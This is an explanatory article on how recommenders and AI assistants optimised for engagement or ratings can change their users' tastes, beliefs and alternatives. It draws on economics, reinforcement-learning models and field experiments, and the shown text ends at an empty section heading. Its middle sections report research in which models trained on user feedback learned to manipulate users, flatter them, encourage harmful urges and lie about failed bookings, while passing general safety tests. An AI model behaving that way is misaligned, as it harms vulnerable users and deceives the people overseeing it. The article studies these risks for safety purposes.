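# Evaluating AI assistants and recommenders that shape the demand they serve

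## What does it mean for a product to shape the demand it serves?

A recommender chooses and orders the items each user sees on a website or app, such as the next video, the posts in a feed, or the row of films on a home screen. An AI assistant is a conversational program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks on request. The company that runs either product, called its deployer, sets the product's goals and usually also measures how well it meets them.

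For recommenders, the aim is mostly engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and return visits. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) says that most of these systems rank items by predicted engagement, although engagement is often only a crude proxy for what users get out of the items. Deployers rarely collect data on that benefit.

Assistants have a more mixed set of aims. OpenAI trains ChatGPT by having the model write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model towards the answers with higher scores. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scoring considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like them. Before a release, OpenAI also tries the new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their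 choices between two answers side by side, and their usage patterns. These ratings are satisfaction signals, meaning users' own reports of approval.

Some companies that deploy assistants say they do not seek attention for its own sake. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that helpfulness does not mean pleasing the user, and ties it to care for people's deeper interests. A company still needs something it can observe to find out whether it has achieved that intent. Return visits are a reasonable measure if people come back because the last visit did them good.

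Safety testing has mostly focused on other risks. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests that could block a ChatGPT release in early 2025 dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for work on threats to thinking and mental health, such as loss of skill and addiction. They found 10 articles among about 18,000 from 2025. A keyword search misses work that uses other words, so the true number is probably higher, but hardly by enough to make such work common.

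### Why use normally counts as evidence

Economists call the underlying idea revealed preference. If a woman chose tea when she could have had coffee at the same price, she preferred tea. Nobody has to question her or decide what is good for her. This restraint is a merit, and in the conceptual preprint *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) credits it with protecting the variety of ways people choose to live.

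However, we can only infer that people benefit from a product they use if two conditions hold. Their choice to use it must express what they want on reflection, and something other than the product must determine what they want and what alternatives they have.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when people's choices don't reflect what they want on reflection. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their formal model, a user watches one item after another, and part of her acts on impulse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each item is worth 2 to her until she has had enough, that the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, and that after each item there is a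 90% chance she would still like another. If she follows her considered judgement, she watches 10 items on average, for a net gain of 10. If an impulse also carries her on to the next item 90% of the time, whether or not she has had enough, she watches an average of nine more items that give her nothing. Her sessions nearly double, to 19 items, and her net gain drops to 1. If the impulse works 92% of the time, she loses more than she gains from a visit, and since she can foresee this, she stays away.

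A deployer who tracked only session length would have counted every step until the user quit as an improvement. In this model, though, her wants never change. The rest of the problem concerns the other condition, where the product changes the user or her circumstances.

### Five ways a product can raise demand for itself

Demand here means how much a person would choose to use a product, given their tastes, habits, beliefs and alternatives. The most familiar way for a product to raise demand is to form a taste or a habit. Suppose a commuter who used to look out of the train window starts watching short cooking clips on an app. Three months later, he reaches for his phone before the doors close, and a half-hour cookery programme feels slow. The app has made him want something he did not want before, which researchers call an induced preference change.

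A product can also change people's beliefs without changing their tastes. A local news feed that puts every burglary at the top may convince a man that his quiet street is dangerous. He always wanted to be safe, but now he checks the feed every night because he thinks safety requires it.

Demand can also grow because the outside option, the best thing a person could do or turn to without the product, gets weaker. A woman who used to ring her sister about trouble at work asks an assistant instead, because it is available at midnight and she doesn't have to hear about her sister's week in return. After a year the sisters hardly speak, and a call out of the blue would be awkward. Her alternative to the assistant has become worse, even though the assistant's answers are no better than they were. Kleinberg and colleagues model the outside option as a fixed quantity, the value of the user's activities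 away from the platform, and a user without impulses signs on only if the content is worth at least that much. If that value falls, people who used to stay away will join even though the content hasn't changed.

A user's own skills are technically part of her outside option, because she could do the task herself. They deserve separate treatment because if she loses a skill, she lacks it whichever alternative she turns to. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a collection of young adults' accounts of dependence on AI, one participant noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Such reports record how people feel about their abilities, but there is also some experimental support. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to an AI did worse and gave up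 more often than people who had never used it.

Skill loss can make a better assistant bad for its users as a group, even when it benefits everyone at a given level of skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) sets this out in a model where output depends on the sum of a person's skill, effort and AI assistance, and welfare is output minus a penalty for effort. In an invented example, 80% of a workforce is skilled, with a welfare of 10, and the rest are unskilled, with a welfare of 4, so the average is 8.8. A better assistant raises the two levels to 11 and 5, but people practise less and the skilled share falls to 50%, which lowers the average to 8. The model produces such a fall only under certain conditions on how skill and assistance interact, and unreliable AI answers do not cause a fall in welfare at a single level of skill.

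The remaining way a product can shape demand is to draw in other people until staying out becomes a disadvantage. When the parents of a school class arrange all their lifts in one app, a mother who deletes it leaves her child without a lift. She may dislike the app as much as ever, but each parent who joins makes it harder for her to do without it.

From here on, "dependence" means reliance on a product that continues or grows without a matching benefit, or that weakens the person's alternatives. It is not a clinical diagnosis, and plenty of heavy use does not meet this definition.

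### Discovery and plain improvement

Discovery and product improvement look the same in a usage log. An example of discovery is a recommender that plays a woman a Malian guitarist who is new to her, and she listens to him for a month. She would have liked his music five years earlier if a friend had played it for her, so the recommender gave her new information but did not change her tastes. An example of improvement is a map app that starts to show roadworks and gives quicker routes. Drivers open it twice as often, while their paper maps and sense of direction remain as good as before.

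In practice these distinctions are blurry. Someone who comes to love opera after thirty hours of listening has both discovered and acquired a taste, and it would be odd to count that against whoever played it to her. Improvement can also turn into one of the five routes over time. For example, drivers who follow a very good map app for ten years may no longer know their way across town. An analyst who has data only on clicks and return visits cannot tell these cases apart, because all of them increase both.

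### Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

Economists argued over products that create their own demand long before recommenders existed. The best-known statement of the idea is in *The Affluent Society* (1958), where the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith devoted a chapter to what he called the dependence effect. He meant that wants depend on production, which is a broader idea than a user's dependence on a product. Galbraith argued that if production creates the wants it satisfies, those wants cannot justify it, because wants can be urgent only if they are the person's own. He was responding to the belief that a rich society must keep raising output because people's wants remain urgent however much they have.

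Galbraith imagined a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. He saw every reason to find the man these goods, however silly the wants. But if the man had bred the demons himself and each purchase stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith saw two such mechanisms in the economy. Emulation makes people want what their neighbours consume, and advertising has what he took to be the central function of creating desires that did not exist before. He concluded that one can no longer assume welfare is greater at a higher level of production than at a lower one, since it "may be the same."

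In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) agreed that most wants are not innate but denied that this makes them unimportant. He wrote that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody felt a need for novels before novels existed, his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature. If a want were unimportant because somebody had to supply the thing first, he argued, literature and music would have very little value.

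Hayek also argued that no producer has the power to "determine" wants in any real sense. Producers try to shape what people want, but each is one influence among many, including rival producers and the example of other consumers, and the buyer still chooses between all the offers. Later events gave this argument some support. David Henderson, in his short biography of Galbraith for Econlib, points to General Motors, which Galbraith had treated as able to decree the proper shape of a car. The company's share of the American market fell from about 50% in the 1960s to less than half that by 2005.

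On the origin of wants Hayek's reply succeeds. That a person learned a want from a product is no reason to discount it, and anyone who objects to a recommender purely because its users acquired their tastes there has to explain what is wrong with a good literature teacher. (Whether preferences that a product has changed deserve the same weight as the earlier ones is a harder matter, and it comes up again later.)

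The argument about power is less secure for present-day products. Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He was thinking of many uncoordinated firms displaying goods to everyone at once. A recommender picks each item for one person, records the response and picks again, and on a social network it also selects which of her friends' examples she sees. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party host who can bioengineer the chips. Such systems are still some way short of determining wants, and people do abandon apps, but how much influence they have is an empirical question.

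Hayek's reply is also only about wants. Reading Trollope leaves a person able to do everything she could do before, and usually a little more. The woman who has lost touch with her sister and the programmer whose skills are fading have not acquired a new taste that his reply could defend. One of Galbraith's own images fits their cases better than it fits his argument about urgency. He describes a humanitarian who begs passers-by for money for more hospital beds and doesn't notice that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full. The injured people's need for beds is genuine and as urgent as any other patient's, but the doctor's conduct is still objectionable because he caused that need.

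### Ana and the choice of baseline

In a hypothetical case, Ana starts using a product worth 6 units to her. Her best alternative is worth 5, so the product adds 1. A year later the product is still worth 6, but her best alternative is worth only 3 because she has dropped her evening class and lost the skill of doing the work herself. If a researcher now asks what she would lose by giving up the product, the accurate answer is 3. The product's apparent value has tripled even though the product has not improved.

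Everything turns on the baseline, the situation with which one compares life with the product.

| Baseline | Worth of life without the product | Gain from the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's life before she took it up | 5 | 1 |
| Ana's life now, if the product vanished tomorrow | 3 | 3 |
| Ana's life now, had she never taken it up | 5 if the product caused the decay; 3 if something else did | 1 or 3 |

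Removing the product is a fair test of how much Ana now relies on it, but the test overstates how much the product has helped her, because it counts the 2 points that the product took away as a benefit. Suppose the deployer then lets quality decline until the product is worth 4. Ana is now worse off than before she started, when she had 5, but she sensibly keeps using the product each day because she would have only 3 without it. Revealed preference explains that choice correctly but wrongly implies that the product has left her better off.

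Using life before the product as the baseline can also mislead, because other things change over a year. If the evening class would have closed for lack of funds anyway, Ana's alternatives would be at 3 with or without the product, so a product worth 6 adds 3. If she would otherwise have spent the year getting good at something, raising her alternatives to 7, the same product leaves her 1 worse off, however highly she rates it. As Ruan puts it in general terms, value is the difference that a thing makes relative to a credible counterfactual, which for Ana is the year she would have had without the product. A deployer can only estimate that year from people who did go without it.

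## Why would a system trained on engagement or approval learn to change its users?

A product can reshape its users' wants or weaken their alternatives even if nobody at the company deploying it intends this. The usual explanation starts from reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error. At each step, the system takes an action based on its situation, or state. The action leads to a new state and earns a numerical reward. Training adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon. A chess program rewarded only for winning will learn to sacrifice a knight for a checkmate twenty moves later, although nobody taught it to sacrifice.

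A recommender is usually rewarded when the user clicks or keeps watching, and an assistant may be rewarded when she presses thumbs-up. Whether she does so tomorrow depends partly on what she saw today, so she is part of the environment that the system acts on. Unlike a chess program, which can't change the rules for winning, the system can influence what will earn it reward later. If some change in her would produce more clicks, an action that causes the change can earn more reward, just as sacrificing a knight can when it helps a chess program win.

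Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a system's outputs cause in the data it later receives. Such a shift can be harmless or even the purpose of the system, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) described a simulation of media recommendation in which Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action, learned a policy that altered the simulated users' tastes. In both papers' simulations, the researchers wrote the rule by which users change, so the results are evidence that training can exploit such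 a rule if people follow one.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the problem a general mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and one fixed reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process lets the reward function change. It adds the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything about her that affects how she rates the system's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the reward for the same action can change when her cognitive state does. An action can change the user's cognitive state as well as the state of the world, so the transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability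 that action a, taken in state s with a user in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′.

A designer now has to choose which of the user's reward functions should score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible choices. When a recommender learns from engagement by reinforcement learning, the choice is implicit. Each click reflects the user's reward function at that moment, so training maximises the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t.

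In the paper's main example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his original outlook. The rewards are as follows.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show Bob conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Scored by Bob's altered preferences | −100 | +100 |

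The original Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100, but watching it changes him, and the altered Bob scores each later one at +100.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system always leaves him alone | Total if it always shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H and influencing him earns 100(H − 1) − 100, so influencing him earns more at any horizon above 2. A table in the paper's appendix lists this example among those where influence earns more at every horizon, which does not fit these rewards. If all ten steps were scored by Bob's original preferences, the conspiracy policy would total −1,000.

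The same rewards also describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman off the sofa, which many people would welcome. The incentive depends only on the reward values, which are the same whether the influence is good or bad for the person.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends on some of them. If the altered Bob gave each conspiracy video 10 instead of 100, the system would never recover its initial loss from influencing him. The example also gives Bob no way to leave. If half of all Bobs quit for good after the first video, and so gave the system no further reward, influence would still increase its expected total reward, but only from a horizon of 4 steps instead of 3. If nine in ten quit, influence would never increase it. The argument therefore holds only if changed users give the system more reward than unchanged ones, by enough to make up for the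 users it drives away.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of cases, in which there are two possible reward functions, actions have deterministic outcomes, and a user who has changed cannot change back. If the average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average without it, then changing the user is the best policy at every horizon above some length. The system gives up reward only once to change the user, and the higher average reward continues afterward.

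### Shortening the horizon

A deployer could respond by training only for short horizons. This works for Bob, because a system with a horizon of one or two steps leaves him alone. It also rules out influence that takes many steps, since the system can't try it during training.

However, a system with a short horizon also ignores the delayed harm of influence that brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets an extra click now but loses some of the user's trust later. A system with a one-step horizon picks the clickbait every time, while a system with a longer horizon takes the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and that YouTube's tests succeeded. They warn that longer horizons could also let a system learn to build addictive viewing patterns. This risk is hypothetical, and they consider it an open question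 whether current recommenders find such strategies.

There is also not always a single horizon length that separates safe horizons from unsafe ones. In one of their constructed cases, leaving the user alone earns a reward of 1 per step, while influencing the user earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A deployer who shortened the horizon from 30 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive to influence the user.

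### Leaving changes in the user out of the reward

Another approach keeps the long horizon and changes what counts as reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the environment delicate when it is hard to say what they should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately trying to influence them. Their main example is users' preferences. Few designers would want to specify which political views a recommender should reward, so the aim is to remove any gain from moving those views in either direction.

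A path-specific objective removes any gain in reward that comes from changing the user's preferences. The designer picks a default action d, such as doing nothing, and estimates how the user's preferences would have developed under it. Ordinary training scores an action a as U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ stands for the user's preferences after that action. The path-specific objective instead uses U(a, Z_d), where Z_d stands for her estimated preferences after the default action.

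If the default is to leave Bob alone, the calculation uses a version of him who never becomes a conspiracy theorist. Every conspiracy video therefore scores −100, no matter how many the system shows, so the best policy over any time horizon is to leave him alone.

The system can still respond to changes it didn't cause. In one of the paper's toy settings, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10. A robot trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1, but if the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path. A recommender trained this way could likewise adapt to a user whose tastes had changed for her own reasons.

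Farquhar and colleagues also tried the path-specific objective in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on what they get come back more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The objective slowed the drift in preferences, with about the same accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Preferences still drifted, even under random recommendations, because exposure alone changes users in this simulation. An accurate recommender also repeatedly shows each user her favourite topic, which speeds up the drift even though nothing rewards the drift.

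The method's safety therefore depends on the side effects of good recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues call the necessary property stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to harm it. They accept that stability is hard to prove, and mention that the content a user finds most interesting, given her present outlook, might also be the content that would radicalise her. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues define an incentive to influence more broadly. In their definition, an objective creates such an incentive if every policy that is optimal for it makes preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system, whether or not the reward depends on the difference.

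A deployer would also need to know what the user's preferences would have been under the default. Experiments cannot establish this beyond a single step without further assumptions, so designers have to rely on a simulator or an approximation. Ana's year without the product was hard to estimate for the same reason.

### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

Assistants can earn reward from their users too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on user ratings affects a language model. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training.

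In each round, the model answered simulated users, and another language model rated the answers in the users' place. Conversations with especially good ratings counted as thumbs-up, and those with especially bad ratings as thumbs-down. The researchers then adjusted the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples without needing pairs of answers to the same question. They repeated this with the adjusted model until the ratings levelled off. The experiments placed simulated users in four settings.

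| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user cannot see it | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks and steer the user towards it |
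| Politics | Asks a question that gives away an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so it is unsurprising that those answers received high ratings. But the model rarely behaved badly at the start, and training led it to harmful answers using only the ratings and random variation in its answers.

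When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable and the other 98% rewarded sound advice, the trained model encouraged harm when talking to the 2% and gave the rest proper advice. This policy earns the highest average rating, so being rare does not protect exploitable users if the model can identify them from the conversation. In the main version, the background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

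Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's views or conduct regardless of merit. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and the one trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same. A likely reason is that general tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

The researchers tried to prevent the problem in two ways. Adding standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, raised the model's test scores but hardly improved its conduct in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to notice.

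The experiment used simulated users in conversations of only one or two turns, and most of those users did not change during them. It is good evidence that a model trained on ratings learns to find weaknesses users already have, and weaker evidence that it creates new ones. In the setting closest to Bob's, the model gives advice on an action, and a user who tries the harmful thing has a good experience and then rates the model higher. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic. For evidence from real people, they cite a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback misled the people who judged their answers. A milder form of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a markedly sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The company attributed the sycophancy partly to a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

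### Systems that do not plan ahead

Most deployed systems do not plan over long horizons, so Bob's arithmetic may not apply to them. Many recommenders choose the next item with the highest predicted value, and training on human feedback usually rewards assistants for one answer at a time. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They expect this to change as training methods improve.

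The objection is a strong one against the claim that a system slowly shapes a user towards some distant goal. It does not apply to clickbait or flattery, which bring engagement or approval immediately. It also assumes that a system that optimizes only one step ahead cannot end up with a long-term strategy, which is not always true.

Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. Such a system does not plan ahead, but the watch time it maximises includes what the user watches later in the session. Each time the company retrains it on new data, its predictions reflect the effects of the previous version's choices.

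In Bob's case, suppose a session has ten steps and the company starts by picking items at random to collect data. Original Bobs who get a conspiracy video at the first step average −280 for the session, while those left alone average −215. A recommender trained on this data leaves original Bobs alone but keeps showing conspiracy videos to Bobs who have already converted, because they like them. The company still picks at random occasionally, so an original Bob sometimes gets a conspiracy video. He converts, the recommender shows him nine more, and his session totals 800, compared with 100 for a Bob left alone. After the second round of training, the recommender shows every Bob conspiracy videos. In both rounds, it only chooses the item with the highest predicted total.

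Carroll and colleagues argue that with sufficiently accurate predictions, this cycle of deployment and retraining converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full period of the metric. Real recommenders fall short of that ideal because long-term results are hard to predict accurately, the world changes between rounds, and companies rearrange the output to add variety. How much these things weaken the effect is unknown.

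### Selection through product tests

Long-term results can also influence the system when the company decides which version of a product to keep. The closest experimental evidence comes from Krueger and colleagues, who used population-based training. This method trains several learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst performers with copies of the best.

In one test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict next time. A learner trained in the ordinary way keeps guessing zero, because its training corrects each error separately and doesn't reward it for making later guesses easier. When the researchers added the copying step, learners often ended up guessing above 0.5, because that step compares learners by their error at the end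 of each interval, by which point those that have made their own task easier are ahead. In the simulated recommender, the same step made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy. They moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the number-guessing test but failed in the recommender simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the recommender experiment, moving the learners slowed learning and drift at first, but later made recommendations more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

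A company that runs product tests does something similar to the copying step. Suppose it gives one version of an assistant to 100,000 users and another version to a different 100,000, and after eight weeks keeps the version that more people still use. The first version answers and stops. The second ends each answer with an offer to do something more, and by the fourth week some of its users are in the habit of asking it about everything. The second version wins, with 44% of its users still active against 42% for the first. The company releases it and uses it as the starting point for the next test. After a dozen such rounds the product may be very good at forming habits, although no engineer asked for that and the model never planned beyond its current answer.

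Retention rises when users lose skills or alternatives, not only when their tastes change, so the tests can favour any of the five ways a product raises demand for itself. They also favour real improvements, perhaps more often.

Krueger and colleagues did not study product tests, so applying their simulation's results to actual companies is an inference. Companies do have the main ingredients. OpenAI, for example, tries new models on a few users and tracks return visits. But a company compares a handful of versions, while the simulation ran through thousands of steps, and companies usually weigh other things besides retention. The versions also have to differ in how they affect users, and the test has to run long enough for the effect to appear. If a habit takes a month to form, it cannot count in the product's favour in a one-week test, but it can in a three-month test, even though the longer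 test may seem more careful.

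## Do recommender systems change what people want?

A recommender can gain by changing its users, but that does not show that the recommenders people use every day change what their users want. Suppose a man watched one woodworking video a week in January and ten a week in June. The app's logs record the increase, but four things could explain it.

A man may watch more woodworking videos because the app is showing him more of them, perhaps after the company decided to promote them. He may have discovered that he already liked woodworking, which he could also have found out from a neighbour with a lathe. The recommender may have updated its estimate of his tastes after he lingered on one video, so his feed now has more of what he would always have watched. Or the videos may have given him a new taste, which is an induced preference change.

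| Explanation | What changed | Data that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What the app shows him | His viewing falls back when the feed does, and he chooses as before from any given menu |
| Preference discovery | What he knows about his own tastes | People with different histories choose alike once they have all tried the same wide range |
| Recommender updating | What the system has inferred about him | His feed stays different after the original cause has ended, and freezing the system removes the effect |
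| Induced preference change | What he wants | People who got different feeds by chance still choose differently, even from the same menu and after the same wide experience |

Viewing totals are consistent with all four. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a record of what the app offered each person, random variation in what it offered different people, and a later period in which everyone chooses from the same options. None of the field experiments below has all three.

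### Better recommendations at Netflix

Netflix recommends thrillers mainly to people who already like them, so their watching thrillers is weak evidence that the recommendations influenced them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by modeling which title, if any, a subscriber watches on a given day. In the model, a title's appeal depends on what the subscriber has watched before, plus a bonus if the homepage recommends it. The researchers, most of them Netflix employees, estimated the bonus from 35 days of viewing by about two million Americans. They relied on differences in recommendations between otherwise similar users, which arise because the system deliberately makes some recommendations at random.

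Subscribers to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than the average subscriber who doesn't get the recommendation. A model of Netflix viewing attributes 51.3% of that gap to their already being more interested in the title, and 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The other 41.9% comes from targeting, because Netflix selects people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by 16%.

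To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, showing each group more of some kinds of title and less of others. The model's predictions of how viewing would change had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. This supports exposure as an explanation, meaning that people watch what a well-targeted homepage shows them. The model also lets tastes change with viewing history, but Zielnicki and colleagues did not try to distinguish people who became interested in sport because of a sports film from people who were already interested.

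*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which followed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. A holdout group kept the recommender as it stood on the first day, while everyone else received each improvement as Netflix released it. With the improvements, people watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more different titles, and the share of sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%. These gains are tiny, but they come from two months of routine work on a system that Netflix has refined for two decades.

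Aridor and colleagues attribute the gains to better matching, since recommendations shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles that suit particular people. Users gave 0.57% more thumbs-up in total, but the share of plays that received one fell slightly, perhaps because people were also watching titles they cared less about. The researchers assume that a recommendation influenced users as strongly at the end of the 60 days as at the start. That is plausible over so short a time, but it means the study supports exposure as an explanation and can't show whether tastes changed. Giving both groups the same recommender for a further period would have shown whether any difference between them lasted once their recommendations were equally good.

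### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to encourage people to go to sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds, kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. It stopped boosting them for each user once one clip had appeared in that user's feed.

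Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed 200,000 of the platform's users, half with the boost and half without. During the campaign, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed higher for about six weeks after the campaign, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

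The researchers suggest that the recommender had been showing some users little celebrity content, and so had little data on whether they would watch it. In their account, users' responses to the clips supplied that data, and the system updated and changed their feeds. The logs fit this account. Games, anime and sports, which tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity content, gained a larger share of recommendations, while books and cars lost some, and these shifts persisted after the boost ended. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not increase.

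This is the best field evidence for recommender updating, although it does not rule out changes in the users. People also became more likely to watch what the system offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at picking videos within each category, but they cannot fully rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more. They also argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed. But a habit of late-night scrolling could have formed in addition to the updating, and such a habit would not require people to watch more live streams.

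The effect is also large enough to call for caution. By the study's estimates, people who saw a clip because of the boost spent nearly twice as long on the app at night that week, even though the boost changed at most one video in a daily feed of about 400. The recommender also appeared to learn most about users with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity content, but the differences between exposure groups are not statistically significant. Repeating the experiment on another platform would be useful.

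If the explanation is right, inferring tastes from usage can mislead researchers. Two months after a one-week campaign, a researcher without access to the feeds would have found people watching more games and fewer book videos, and might well have concluded that their tastes had changed.

### Paying people to use their phones less

The strongest evidence of habit comes from an experiment that changed people's behaviour without changing the apps. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020. An app on each phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use.

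While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that use today raises demand tomorrow. The participants predicted the lasting effect quite accurately, but they hardly acted on it. They learned of the payments three weeks in advance, and someone who took the habit fully into account would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. Their response was at most 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for such a person.

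A separate random group got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit once they reached it. The tool was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, which makes little sense unless they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

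Allcott and colleagues then estimated that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, if people had no self-control problems and used the apps only as much as they would have chosen in advance. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because use is habit-forming. Each day of overuse raises demand on later days, so removing it every day lowers use further over time.

The 31% estimate includes impulses that people had before they installed the apps, so it is not the share of use that the apps created. It also depends on a model's assumptions about, for example, how quickly a habit fades. The effect of self-control problems varies widely between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, puts it below 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and above 100 minutes for 13%. The participants chose to join after seeing an advertisement,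 and the data predate most of the growth of short-video feeds. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults makes the estimate larger.

Habit is a change in what people want, at least in the sense of what they tend to choose. Since the payments changed only the users' own behavior, no company decision about exposure can explain the lasting drop. But there are other possible explanations. Some people may have found that they liked their evenings better without Facebook. The feed may also have become worse at holding users' attention after getting less of it for three weeks, which would be recommender updating in reverse. The brief notes that habit formation can reflect learning that benefits the user. Because the experiment covered whole apps, including web browsers, its results don't show how much of the habit is due to recommenders.

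### Feeds and political opinions

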